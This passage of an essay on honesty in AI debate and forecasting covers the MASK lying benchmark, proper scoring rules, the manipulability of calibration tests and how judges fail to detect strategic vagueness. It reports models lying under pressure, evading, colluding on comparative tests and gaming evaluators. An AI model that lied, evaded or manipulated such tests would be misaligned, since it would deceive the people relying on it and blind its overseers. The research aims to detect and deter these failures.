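An honest prover therefore states its credence, or at least uses words that convey it. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, describes a model that answers 50 trivia questions with an internal confidence of 70% each and gets 35 right. Its internal confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", so people who trust it will be wrong 30% of the time, with no warning about any particular answer.

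One objection is that a bare answer doesn't always imply certainty. In a pub quiz, everyone understands that an answer is a best guess. So premise 3 depends on what the judge expects, and a prover can honestly give a bare answer if the judge knows it may be only a best guess. The objection is fair, but it doesn't justify a bare answer when the prover has just been asked how likely something is.

Another objection is that an AI model may have no stable belief to report. It may give 15% when asked one way and 40% when asked another. In reply, Friedl and colleagues cite a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. Roughly, an AI system that keeps performing close to optimally as its surroundings change must have learned an accurate model of what causes what. Capable provers should therefore have something like beliefs about the things they handle well, but they may still have no settled credence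 about a new research project. In that case, the prover can report that its estimates run from 15% to 40% depending on how it approaches the question. This is more honest than choosing one of the numbers, and it shows the funder that none of them should be relied on.

DeVilling avoids attributing beliefs to the model by comparing the confidence of its answer with the evidence it has. This test is useful, but it measures whether confidence is justified, so it would classify the overconfident prover as dishonest even though that prover believes its answer.

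A third difficulty is that a model's internal probability may differ from the one it states. Its credence could be the probability with which it would produce the word "yes", the percentage it writes when asked, or the probability implied by its actions, such as how much of a budget it would spend on the project. Evans and colleagues suggest that a belief should predict what a system does when it acts competently, and should correspond to the computations that cause its behaviour. By that test, the probability of "yes" is a doubtful candidate, because it partly reflects habits of wording. If the percentage a prover writes differs from the one that guides its actions, the prover is either insincere or mistaken about itself. This objection doesn't defeat the argument, but a judge who sees only the written percentage can't tell whether the prover has complied.

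Finally, premise 2 fails when there is nothing to have a credence in, as may be true of a borderline case of "promising". Similarly, Friedl and colleagues ask how an AI system could honestly answer a question about something that has no counterpart in its model of the world. ARC regards the core difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge as learning to translate between an AI system's model of the world and a person's.

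The best reply is to limit the conclusion to the parts of a question that have a factual answer. Premise 1 still applies to the rest. A prover shouldn't claim to be neutral if it favours one set of values, or invent a preference to please the judge if it has none.

### Measuring honesty separately from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested models for honesty in the belief sense. They first asked a model neutral questions to find out what it believed. For many facts, they repeated the question and asked related ones, and if the answers disagreed, they recorded that the model had no belief. They then gave the model a reason to lie, for example by having it write material that would look better with a false claim. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief. They scored the accuracy of its beliefs separately.

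They ran about 1,500 examples on 30 models. Among the ten whose figures they highlight, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6% of cases, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A developer therefore can't use a model's accuracy as a measure of its honesty.

Newer models have done much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses a private set of questions, honesty scores range from about 42% to 96%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of an Anthropic report from April 2026, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

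Improvement hasn't been steady, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released that September, reports that it is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When instructed to assert something it knows to be false, it complies more often if it judges that the claim would do little harm. On factual questions without access to sources, it declines to answer less often than Claude Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. The extra wrong answers are dishonest only if the model didn't believe them or stated them more confidently than it believed them.

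A model can evade often and still get a high MASK score, because the score is the share of answers that aren't lies. That share includes evasive answers and cases where the model has no clear belief, which together make up about 25–35% of responses, according to Scale Labs. In the 2025 tests, no model stated its belief outright in more than 46% of cases. When a reader raised this in an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, the reply was that a model which always evades should count as never lying, because it never asserts a falsehood. A prover that answered every question with "some people say" would therefore get a perfect score. Distinguishing that prover from one with good reason to hedge requires a different kind of experiment.

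The benchmark also leaves out omissions and questions whose answers people widely dispute, so it would miss the selective prover. It can also miss the base-rate prover, because Ren and colleagues treat what a model says when nothing pushes it to lie as its belief. If the prover says 10% both under pressure and under neutral questioning, the test will record 10% as its belief and find no lie. The test would also find no lie from a prover that has learned to please people whether or not anyone is pressuring it.

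### A working definition

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document on how the company's models should behave, combines several of the five definitions. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* calls the document's standards of honesty high. Under the 2026 text, Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence, and shouldn't create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. It should also generally avoid deliberate vagueness, though it may openly decline to answer.

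There is a good reason to combine definitions. Belief alone lets the selective prover pass, while impression alone has a stranger gap. Suppose a prover knows that the funder halves every estimate it hears. By saying 50%, it could leave the funder with an accurate impression of the project, but it would have misstated its own view to do so. Requiring both closes both gaps:

An honest answer states the prover's actual view and level of confidence. It leaves the judge with no false impression that the prover could foresee, either about the question or about what the prover knows.

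The base-rate, selective and pleasing provers fail this definition. The overconfident prover passes, as it should, because a sincere mistake isn't a lie. The funder still shouldn't rely on that prover, so accuracy and calibration need separate scores. They can also affect whether an answer is honest. Once the overconfident prover has seen that only half of its 90% claims come true, it can foresee that the next one will mislead, so it has to lower the figure or mention its record. Reflection still has a limited role on questions of value, where a prover can predict the judge's considered view and label it as a prediction.

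This definition leaves some cases unresolved. If training has given a prover a convenient false belief, its answers count as honest, though the funder is no better off than with a liar. The developer could be called dishonest instead, but only if it intended the false belief. It is also unclear how hard a prover has to look for ways its answer could mislead, and one that never checks its record will foresee very few of them.

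Omission is the hardest case. A judge may read only a few sentences, so every prover has to leave things out. A reasonable rule is to include whatever would change the judge's decision. For the lie-detection project, the prover would clearly have to mention the failed test. For caged hens, a graphic description of life in a cage might change the judge's decision, and so might an account of a family that can barely afford eggs. People who disagree about the ban will also disagree about whether leaving out either one is misleading.

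## Scoring rules and calibration tests

A developer can't observe a prover's credence, so it can't reward honesty by comparing what the prover says with what it believes. But when events will eventually settle a question, the developer can base the reward on the outcome, using a rule under which the prover expects the highest reward for stating its actual credence. Economists call such rules proper scoring rules. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, trace them to meteorologists of the 1950s, who wanted to encourage truthful forecasts and identify the more accurate forecasters.

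### The Brier and logarithmic rules

Glenn Brier published the best-known scoring rule in 1950. Its penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if it turns out to be false.

Suppose a prover has 70% credence in a claim. If it reports 0.7, its penalty is 0.3², or 0.09, if the claim is true and 0.7², or 0.49, if it is false. Its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If it reports 0.9 to sound more confident, its expected penalty rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25. If it hedges by reporting 0.5, its penalty is also 0.25, whether the claim is true or false.

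Honesty is the cheapest policy at every other credence too. If p is the credence and y is the stated probability, the expected penalty is

p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y² = (y − p)² + p(1 − p).

The prover can't change the last term by what it says. The first term is zero if it states its credence and positive otherwise.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, a prover with 70% credence would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.7 and only 0.30 for saying 1, so it would do best to claim certainty.

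The logarithmic rule, which dates from 1952, has a different penalty: −ln q, where q is the probability that the prover gave to whatever actually happened. These are the expected penalties for a prover with 70% credence:

| Stated probability | Brier rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Infinite |

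Both penalties are lowest at 70%, but the logarithmic rule is much harsher on false certainty. If a claim is false, saying 99.9% instead of 99% raises the logarithmic penalty from 4.6 to 6.9, while the Brier penalty rises by less than 0.02 and can never exceed 1. The logarithmic rule seems better suited to safety assessments, where wrongly calling a claim "practically certain" could be disastrous. However, its penalty has no upper limit, and nobody can collect an unlimited penalty.

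Proper rules can also rank two inaccurate forecasts differently. Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which the true chance is 70% and two forecasters say 90% and 51%. On average, the 51% forecast scores better under the Brier rule, while the 90% forecast scores better under the spherical rule, which is also proper.

These rules make honesty the best strategy only if the prover's sole objective is its score. The incentive is weak against small lies. A prover that assigns a probability of 0.7 but reports 0.75 adds only 0.0025 to its expected Brier penalty, so a slight reward for pleasing the judge could outweigh it. Neither rule can score a judgement about how much caged hens matter, because no event will settle it. Such questions need methods that score answers against other answers.

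### Calibration and informativeness

The Brier penalty also separates calibration from informativeness. Take all the claims to which a prover gave probability y, and let f be the fraction that proved true. The average penalty on those claims is (y − f)² + f(1 − f). The first term is zero if the prover is calibrated. The second is small if f is close to 0 or 1, which means that the prover has separated the true claims from the false ones.

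Suppose half of all claims are true. A prover that assigns every claim a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has an average penalty of 0.25. Another prover assigns 0.9 to half of the claims and 0.1 to the rest, and 90% of the first group and 10% of the second are true. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its average penalty is only 0.09.

The rule can therefore distinguish between provers that calibration alone can't. The base-rate prover, which gave all hundred research projects a 10% chance, has an average penalty of 0.09. If it had said 25% for the forty with promising pilots and 0% for the rest, its average would have been 0.075. The pleasing prover's answer of 60% would give it an average penalty of 0.31 on the forty promising projects, compared with 0.19 for an honest 25%.

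But a scoring rule penalises sincere mistakes and lies alike, so a bad score doesn't prove dishonesty. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* describes experts who forecast whether attempts to repeat five cancer studies would succeed. None of the attempts succeeded, and the experts' average penalty was 0.40, worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Nothing suggests that they were lying. They were sincerely too optimistic, like the overconfident prover.

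### When only the winner gets paid

AI debate usually rewards the debater that the judge prefers, and forecasting tournaments usually reward the forecaster with the best score. Both give participants an incentive to beat their rivals, which is different from an incentive to get a low penalty.

Suppose two debaters both believe that an event has a 60% chance, and only the one with the lower Brier penalty gets paid. If both say 60%, they tie. If one says 61%, it wins whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time, so the other has a reason to say 62%. This continues until both say 100%, when neither can gain by changing its answer. Both then claim to be certain of an event they think is only 60% likely, even though the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

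The temptation to misreport is stronger if the forecasters disagree. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes 0.8 and its rival says 0.9. If the first reports 0.8, it wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks has a 20% chance. It can raise that chance to 80% by reporting anything above 0.9, because it then wins if the event happens.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care partly about their score and partly about beating someone else, and found that they should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1. People do play forecasting contests strategically. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, told the organisers that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched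 for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Rewarding each debater with its opponent's penalty minus its own solves this problem. If debater A can't affect what debater B says, A can raise its expected reward only by lowering its own expected penalty, so it should state its credence. When both believe 0.6, a debater that states 0.61 now loses 0.0001 on average. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, developed this idea for any number of forecasters by comparing each one's penalty with the average penalty of the others.

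Sometimes a contest has a single prize that can't be divided. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest. A fixed rule has only a few possible results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some changes to its forecast don't affect who wins. The researchers propose a lottery instead. With two forecasters, each starts with a 50% chance of winning, then gains or loses half the difference between their Brier penalties. Suppose A believes the event has a probability of 0.6 and B reports 0.9. Reporting 0.6 gives A a 42.5% chance of winning if the event happens and 72.5% if it doesn't. Given its belief, A's overall chance is 54.5%, and any other report would lower it.

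The disadvantage is that the better forecaster often loses. If A is right about the 60%, B is off by 30 percentage points but still wins 45.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no contest between two forecasters over one event can give the better forecaster a higher chance of winning while keeping honesty the best strategy. If there are many independent events, the organiser can run a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows. Honesty is still the best strategy in this version if the forecasters believe the events are independent.

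Rewarding score differences creates a further problem in a debate. The provers speak in turn and try to persuade, so A may well affect what B says. A could then gain by misleading B, even if this lowered A's own score. A also has a reason to withhold evidence that would improve B's forecast. Such rewards can encourage two provers to give honest forecasts if they answer separately, but they don't encourage them to share what they know.

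### Passing a calibration test in ignorance

A judge may also want to know whether a forecaster knows anything at all. Passing a calibration test doesn't show this, even over a long series of forecasts such as daily chances of rain. A forecaster who knows the true chances will pass in the long run, but Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that one who knows nothing about the weather can pass too.

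Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show how an ignorant forecaster can pass a simpler test, which checks only that the average forecast matches the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster can say 100% whenever its forecasts so far have been too low on average, 0% whenever they have been too high, and 50% when they are exactly right. Whatever the weather, the average forecast moves towards the frequency of rain.

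A calibration test would catch this trick, because the tester looks separately at the days when the forecaster said 100%. Any forecasting method that doesn't use randomness fails the test in some possible weather. For instance, it might rain on every day the method gives less than a 50% chance of rain and stay dry on all the others. Foster and Vohra's forecaster chooses its forecasts partly at random, and it passes with probability 1 on every infinite sequence of wet and dry days. The theorem doesn't limit the number of days this takes or the forecaster's computing power.

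Alvaro Sandroni and others extended the result to many more tests. Olszewski and Sandroni's 2008 theorem covers every test that judges the forecaster only on outcomes so far and the forecasts made for them, and that rarely fails a forecaster who knows the true chances, whatever those chances are. If the test fails such a forecaster at most 5% of the time, an ignorant one can pass with a probability as close to 95% as it likes, however much data the tester collects.

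The proof treats forecasting as a game against nature. If the forecaster knew nature's strategy for generating the weather, even a random one, it could announce the true chances and pass the test 95% of the time. A minimax theorem then implies that a single random mixture of forecasting methods does almost as well against every strategy, without knowing which one nature is using. The proof shows that such a mixture exists, but not that anyone could find it with a reasonable amount of computation.

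The forecaster also has to know the test in advance or, if the tester chooses one at random, the odds of each choice. No single strategy can pass every test of this kind, so a judge could in principle keep the test secret. It would be difficult to keep it secret from an AI prover, which learns from thousands of rewards what scores well on the test.

The theorem is about passing tests, and an ignorant forecaster may still have a poor Brier score. But a tester with only one forecaster can't tell whether a score of 0.25 comes from an ignorant forecaster or from an expert on something that nobody could predict any better.

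### Ways around the theorem

Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that some tests resist manipulation if the forecaster has to hand over a complete theory before any data arrive, instead of forecasting one day at a time. The theory must give the chance of rain after every possible history of weather, including histories that will never happen. Their proof relied on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, removed that assumption and gave an explicit test. In outline, the tester identifies futures that the theory makes extremely improbable, and rejects the theory if one of them occurs. A forecaster who hands over the true theory passes with probability 1. For any random method an ignorant forecaster uses to choose a theory, there are sequences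 of weather on which the forecaster is certain to fail.

This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because Olszewski and Sandroni prove that an ignorant forecaster fails on "most" sequences only in a topological sense that has little to do with probability. In the same sense, a given forecaster is calibrated on very few sequences, even if it is certain that one of them will occur. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail their test. They also describe a version of the test that can reject a theory after finitely many days, but nobody can say in advance how many. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) proves that if the forecaster may propose any theory, no test that reliably passes the true theory can expose strategic forecasters within a number of days set in advance.

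An AI prover could supply the complete theory these tests require more easily than a person could, because a developer can save a copy of the model and ask it for forecasts after any hypothetical history. However, nobody seems to have turned the tests into a practical procedure.

Another way to prevent manipulation is to restrict the theories that a forecaster may propose. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) consider theories of a kind common in statistics, which a forecaster can gradually learn from data. The forecaster has to name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An informed forecaster passes this test, and an ignorant one can't manipulate it. But not every restriction helps. According to Olszewski and Sandroni's 2008 analysis, requiring all chances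 of rain to lie between 20% and 80% doesn't help the tester, but their theorem no longer holds if the chances must stay outside a range such as 40% to 60%.

A tester can also use a test that some real experts will fail. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) gives the tester prior beliefs about the weather and compares the forecaster's record with them. This test usually separates informed forecasters from ignorant ones. It rejects informed forecasters when the tester would quickly have learned the true chances without help, but then the tester hardly needs an expert. *Mostly Calibrated* (Feinberg and Lambert, 2011) gets a similar result with a calibration test.

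A test can also rely on limits to the forecaster's computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a test that uses only actual forecasts and outcomes but takes a great deal of computation to manipulate. How well this protects the judge depends on the prover's computing power, and an advanced AI system may have far more than its judge.

*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) redefines an expert as someone who can find things out, rather than someone who already knows the odds. This change makes it possible to write a contract that experts would accept and charlatans would refuse, which no contract can achieve under the earlier definition.

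In their example, there are two possible outcomes and two theories, and each theory gives a different outcome a 75% chance. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the correct theory 75% of the time. Whoever accepts the contract receives a fixed sum, names the less likely outcome and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs. Suppose the payment is 37, the penalty is 80 and the pilot study costs 5. Someone who thinks the theories are equally likely and can't run the study has a 50% chance of paying the penalty. Their expected loss is 3, so they should refuse the contract. An expert with the same beliefs can run the study and reduce the risk to 37.5%, for an expected gain of 2 after paying for the study.

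This contract suits AI provers that can run experiments or search the literature, but it doesn't deter overconfident ones. A charlatan who is sure that one theory is correct expects to be penalized only 25% of the time and will accept the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract acceptable to every expert will also be accepted by charlatans with certain beliefs.

### Comparing two forecasters

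A second forecaster makes the judge's job much easier, provided that one of the two is informed. Suppose the chance of rain is 90% on half of all days and 10% on the rest, in no particular order. An ignorant forecaster who says 50% every day passes the calibration test, because it rains on half of all days. An informed forecaster says 90% or 10%, whichever is correct for that day. The judge can then test the ignorant forecaster on only the days when the informed one said 90%. It rained on 90% of those days, so the ignorant forecaster's 50% fails the test.

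*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) describes a cross-calibration test. Each forecaster names a narrow range of probabilities for rain, and the judge checks how often it rains for every combination of forecasts that keeps recurring. If one forecaster says 40% and the other says 30% on the same days, the frequency can't match both. Feinberg and Stewart prove that an informed forecaster passes with probability 1, whatever the others do. When an informed forecaster is present, an ignorant one fails for all but a topologically small set of possible true chances. The test doesn't require anyone to supply a complete theory, and it assumes no limit on computing power. It will usually expose the ignorant forecaster in finite time, but there may be no upper limit on that time that holds in every case.

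Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, give a test for comparing two forecasters. The judge multiplies together the probabilities each forecaster gave to what actually happened and prefers the forecaster with the larger product, who is also the one with the lower total penalty under the logarithmic rule. If one forecaster knows the true chances, then with high probability either the test picks that forecaster or the other's forecasts were close to those chances on all but a fixed number of occasions. The judge needs no prior knowledge of the subject.

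Suppose lie-detection projects with promising pilots have a true 25% chance of success, and the judge picks a prover only once the product of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes is a hundred times the other prover's. The judge then needs about fifty finished projects on average to tell a prover that gives a probability of 25% from one that gives 10%. If the second prover gives 24%, the judge needs about 17,000, but the funder then loses very little by trusting the wrong one.

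Comparing forecasters avoids the earlier impossibility result because the informed forecaster knows which theory applies. When only one forecaster is tested, choosing between theories at random does not make that forecaster fail, because they can average the theories and treat the average as the truth. In the rain example, that average is 50%. The average is no longer good enough when the forecaster is compared with an informed rival.

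A comparison still doesn't show that the winner is right. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) imagine two forecasters predicting the tosses of a fair coin, one always giving heads a 60% chance and the other 10%. A sensible comparison favours the first, although both are wrong. *On comparison of expert* (2017), by the same researchers, points out weaknesses in both 2008 tests. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test can favour the wrong forecaster over one with the correct theory. A comparison based on cross-calibration avoids that error but can be inconclusive when there is good reason to prefer one forecaster.

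Comparative tests guarantee less if neither forecaster is informed. Feinberg and Stewart point out that two strategic forecasters can manipulate Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test together. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) cites a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that two uninformed forecasters can pass a comparative test without coordinating, even if the judge has unlimited data. A stricter version of cross-calibration prevents two uninformed forecasters from both passing on most sequences, again in the topological sense, but it also fails some real experts. It works only if the forecasters make their random choices independently, since otherwise they could act as a single forecaster.

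Two copies of the same AI model are unlikely to meet that condition, because they share their training and blind spots and may give the same wrong forecast without colluding. Barreras and Riascos propose a contract that pays each forecaster the difference between their Brier scores plus a small bonus. A cautious forecaster who knows little should refuse it because the rival may be informed. But two ignorant forecasters who always give the same forecast can collect the bonus every time, so a judge who uses this contract should choose provers with different training and sources of information.

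Even with one informed prover, the judge should be careful about how much to trust a good record. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's guarantee still allows an uninformed prover to be badly wrong a limited number of times. An informed prover could likewise forecast accurately for years and then lie about one new AI system. One such lie would hardly matter in a long record of weather forecasts, but the forecast about the new system could be the only one that matters for a safety assessment.

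## Telling careful hedging from evasion

A prover might answer "some people say" to hide its view, or because it doesn't know enough to say more. The MASK benchmark can't distinguish between the two.

Suppose the funder of the lie-detection project asks whether the detector will work on newer AI models, and two provers both answer, "It's too early to say." The funder can't tell from the wording that one answer is a careful hedge and the other an evasion. The first prover has read only the report on the pilot study, which covered one old model, so it is hedging carefully by limiting its claim to what it knows. The second has also read a laboratory log showing that the detector failed on a newer model, and it is evading the question because it withholds that result while appearing to answer.

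A credence counts as knowledge here. A prover that thinks the detector has a 25% chance of success but says only that it's too early to say is also evading, because it has the view the funder asked for. A prover that says "I have an estimate, but I won't give it" isn't evading, although the funder may find that answer just as unhelpful. Anthropic's constitution for Claude makes a similar distinction between deliberate vagueness and openly declining to answer.

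### What a judge should make of "unclear"

Economists have studied the same problem in company managers, who may have private news about profits. If investors know that a manager has news, the manager gains nothing by staying silent. A manager with the best possible news will announce it, so investors take silence to mean something worse. A manager with the second-best news then has a reason to announce it too, and so on until only the worst news is left to hide. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that this argument fails if investors think the manager may have no news, because a manager with bad news can then pass for one who has none. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the model in 1988.

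A prover can do the same. Suppose a claim is true half the time, and the prover knows the answer 60% of the time. It wants the judge to believe the claim. It can't lie outright, perhaps because the judge would catch it, but it can always say "unclear". Over 100 such claims, it will behave like this:

| What the prover knows | Number of claims | What it says | How many are true |
|---|---|---|---|
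| The claim is true | 30 | "True" | 30 |
| The claim is false | 30 | "Unclear" | 0 |
| Nothing either way | 40 | "Unclear" | 20 |

The judge hears "unclear" 70 times, and the claim is true in 20 of those cases. A rational judge therefore assigns the claim a probability of 2/7, or about 29%. The evader gains from this, since confessing would have reduced that probability to zero. The honestly ignorant prover loses, because the judge should assign its claims 50%. A judge who took "unclear" at face value would assign 50% to every such claim, which would be fair to the ignorant prover but would reward the evader even more.

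More generally, if a claim is true with probability p and the prover knows the answer with probability k, the judge's belief after "unclear" should be

p(1 − k) / (1 − pk).

With p at one half, this is 47% for a prover that knows the answer 10% of the time and 9% for one that knows it 90% of the time. It is zero if the prover always knows, so answering "unclear" reveals the answer. Evasion therefore becomes less useful as provers become more knowledgeable, but a knowledgeable prover that doesn't know an answer will have more trouble convincing the judge that it doesn't know.

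The model also covers provers that have credences instead of certain knowledge. Suppose the prover has a credence 60% of the time, and it is equally likely to be any number from 0% to 100%. After "unclear", the judge's belief should then be about 39%. The prover does best to state a credence above that and to say "unclear" if its credence is lower. With 25% credence in the lie-detection project, a prover that wanted the project funded would say "unclear" and leave the funder's belief at 39%. But if the funder thinks the prover has a credence 90% of the time, "unclear" lowers the funder's belief to 24%, and the prover does slightly better by stating its 25% credence. Jung and Kwon found the same pattern in managers, who disclose more bad news when investors think the managers are more likely to be informed.

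These calculations assume that the judge knows which answer the prover wants. If the prover is equally likely to favour either side, the judge has no reason to move from 50% after "unclear", and the prover can evade without penalty. Debate helps because the judge knows which side each debater is on. If both debaters know the same things and neither can lie, the one whose side the answer supports will reveal it. If both say "unclear", neither knows the answer, and the judge can return to 50%.

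With only one prover, the judge can help honest provers by catching some of the evaders. If the judge exposed half of the 30 evasions in the table, 55 cases of "unclear" would remain, and the claim would be true in 20 of them. The judge would then give the ignorant prover's claims a 36% probability of being true instead of 29%.

### What training rewards

How a prover hedges depends partly on what scores well in training. The score often comes from a reward model, an AI model that has learned from people's preferences to rate another model's answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how five reward models treat hedges by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers to questions with known answers. A good reward model should rate a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and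 finally a plain wrong answer. All five instead tended to rate plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in identifying it fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues reduced this bias by finding the pattern in each reward model's internal activity that distinguishes hedged from direct answers, and removing it. The corrected models preferred direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they had ranked wrongly, which is roughly how hedging should work.

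Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found what seems to be the opposite bias. They rewrote answers to 100 questions, mostly about language technology, to make them vaguer, and compared people's preferences with those of AI models. For example, it is vaguer to answer that exercise supports health and enhances well-being than that it reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. Four reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the pairs, and chose the vague version more often than people did. General-purpose models used as judges, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also tended to favour vague answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove false, so the people who produced the training data may have penalised them less. Further training on examples that marked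 the vague version as worse reduced the disagreement by about 23 percentage points.

The two findings are compatible because an answer can be hedged but specific, such as "I'm not sure, but I'd say 25%", or confident but vague, such as "this direction shows considerable promise in several respects". A reward model with both biases would score the second answer higher, even though the first is more honest and gives the funder something to check. The papers tested different reward models, so we can only infer that a single model would have both biases. If one did, training against it would teach a prover to evade without sounding unsure.

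*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that GPT-4o and other AI judges of the time already penalized hedging, while human judges went by whether the answer was correct.

### Detecting strategic vagueness

A judge that could recognise evasions would reduce the incentive to produce them. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested AI judges on what they call strategic vagueness, meaning ambiguous or overcautious answers that look responsive but avoid falsifiable claims. They instructed two small models to be evasive about one topic, such as AI or exercise, and to answer other questions normally. The judges read about 400 answers, half of them evasive. The researchers gave the judges a definition of strategic vagueness in one test and asked only whether an answer contained any hidden manipulation in the other.

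| Judge | Evasions missed, with definition | Normal answers flagged, with definition | Evasions missed, no definition | Normal answers flagged, no definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 12% | 0.5% | 12% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.5% | 96% | 1.5% |
| o3 | 51% | 0% | 100% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |

Without the definition, three of these four judges missed almost every evasion. GPT-5.4, the newest, still missed 97% when given definitions of strategic vagueness and nine other kinds of manipulation at once. Most of these models don't seem to treat vagueness as manipulation unless they are told to look for it.

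Three human annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, did better. They used the definition to check 40 of the answers, and their majority verdict was correct every time. But they often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the second-lowest figure among the ten kinds of manipulation in the study.

Evasions are probably much rarer in ordinary use than in this test, which makes false alarms more of a problem. Suppose 10 answers in 1,000 are evasive. Without the definition, Claude Opus 4 would flag about 9 of them and about 285 normal answers, so only 3% of its flags would be correct. With the definition, it would flag about 9 evasive answers and 5 normal ones, so 65% would be correct. The 65% is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm among 205 normal answers. If the real false-alarm rate were 2%, only 31% of the flags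 would be correct.

The test is also easier than telling hedges from evasions. The evasive answers came from models that had been told to be vague, and the researchers didn't set out to include careful hedges by models that lacked the answer, so a judge could do well just by noticing vague language. As an example of strategic vagueness, Srivastav and colleagues describe a model that listed what "some studies suggest" about capital punishment without taking a stance. That may have been an evasion, but if the studies conflict and the model has no settled view, the answer was accurate.

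A better experiment would control what information the prover gets. A developer could give the same prover the lie-detection project's files twice, once with the log of the failed test and once without it. If the prover answers "it's too early to say" both times, its answer with the log was evasive, unless the prover overlooked the failed test or had a good reason to disregard it.

### Whether hedges fall on the errors

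A prover that isn't trying to evade can still hedge right answers and state wrong ones plainly. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a crucial detail. They didn't ask the models to express uncertainty. About 75% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time, so hedging was only a weak sign of error. Given one wrong answer and one right answer, a reader who used the hedging to guess which was wrong would succeed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

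The incomplete questions were a good test because a model has to guess what they are about to answer them. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, their error rate rose from 39% to 52%. But they hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions, compared with 22% for complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. They mentioned the missing context or stated their assumptions in only about 6% of their answers to incomplete questions. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging, but many users also want concise answers.

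Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied how people respond to hedges. They used recordings in which a person told an AI system which puzzle pieces to place but couldn't see the board. In the study, 210 participants took that person's position and decided whether to accept the system's placements, only about 36% of which were correct. Different groups saw different messages from the system:

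| Message | Correct placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With a description, and hedges only on errors | 74% | 36% |
| With a description, and hedges placed by the system | 60% | 50% |

With the original messages, participants couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. Specific descriptions helped considerably, which is another reason to prefer specific answers to vague ones. Adding hedges to the errors helped further, and participants who saw them did about as well as a group that could see the board. But the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges, which nobody can do in practice.

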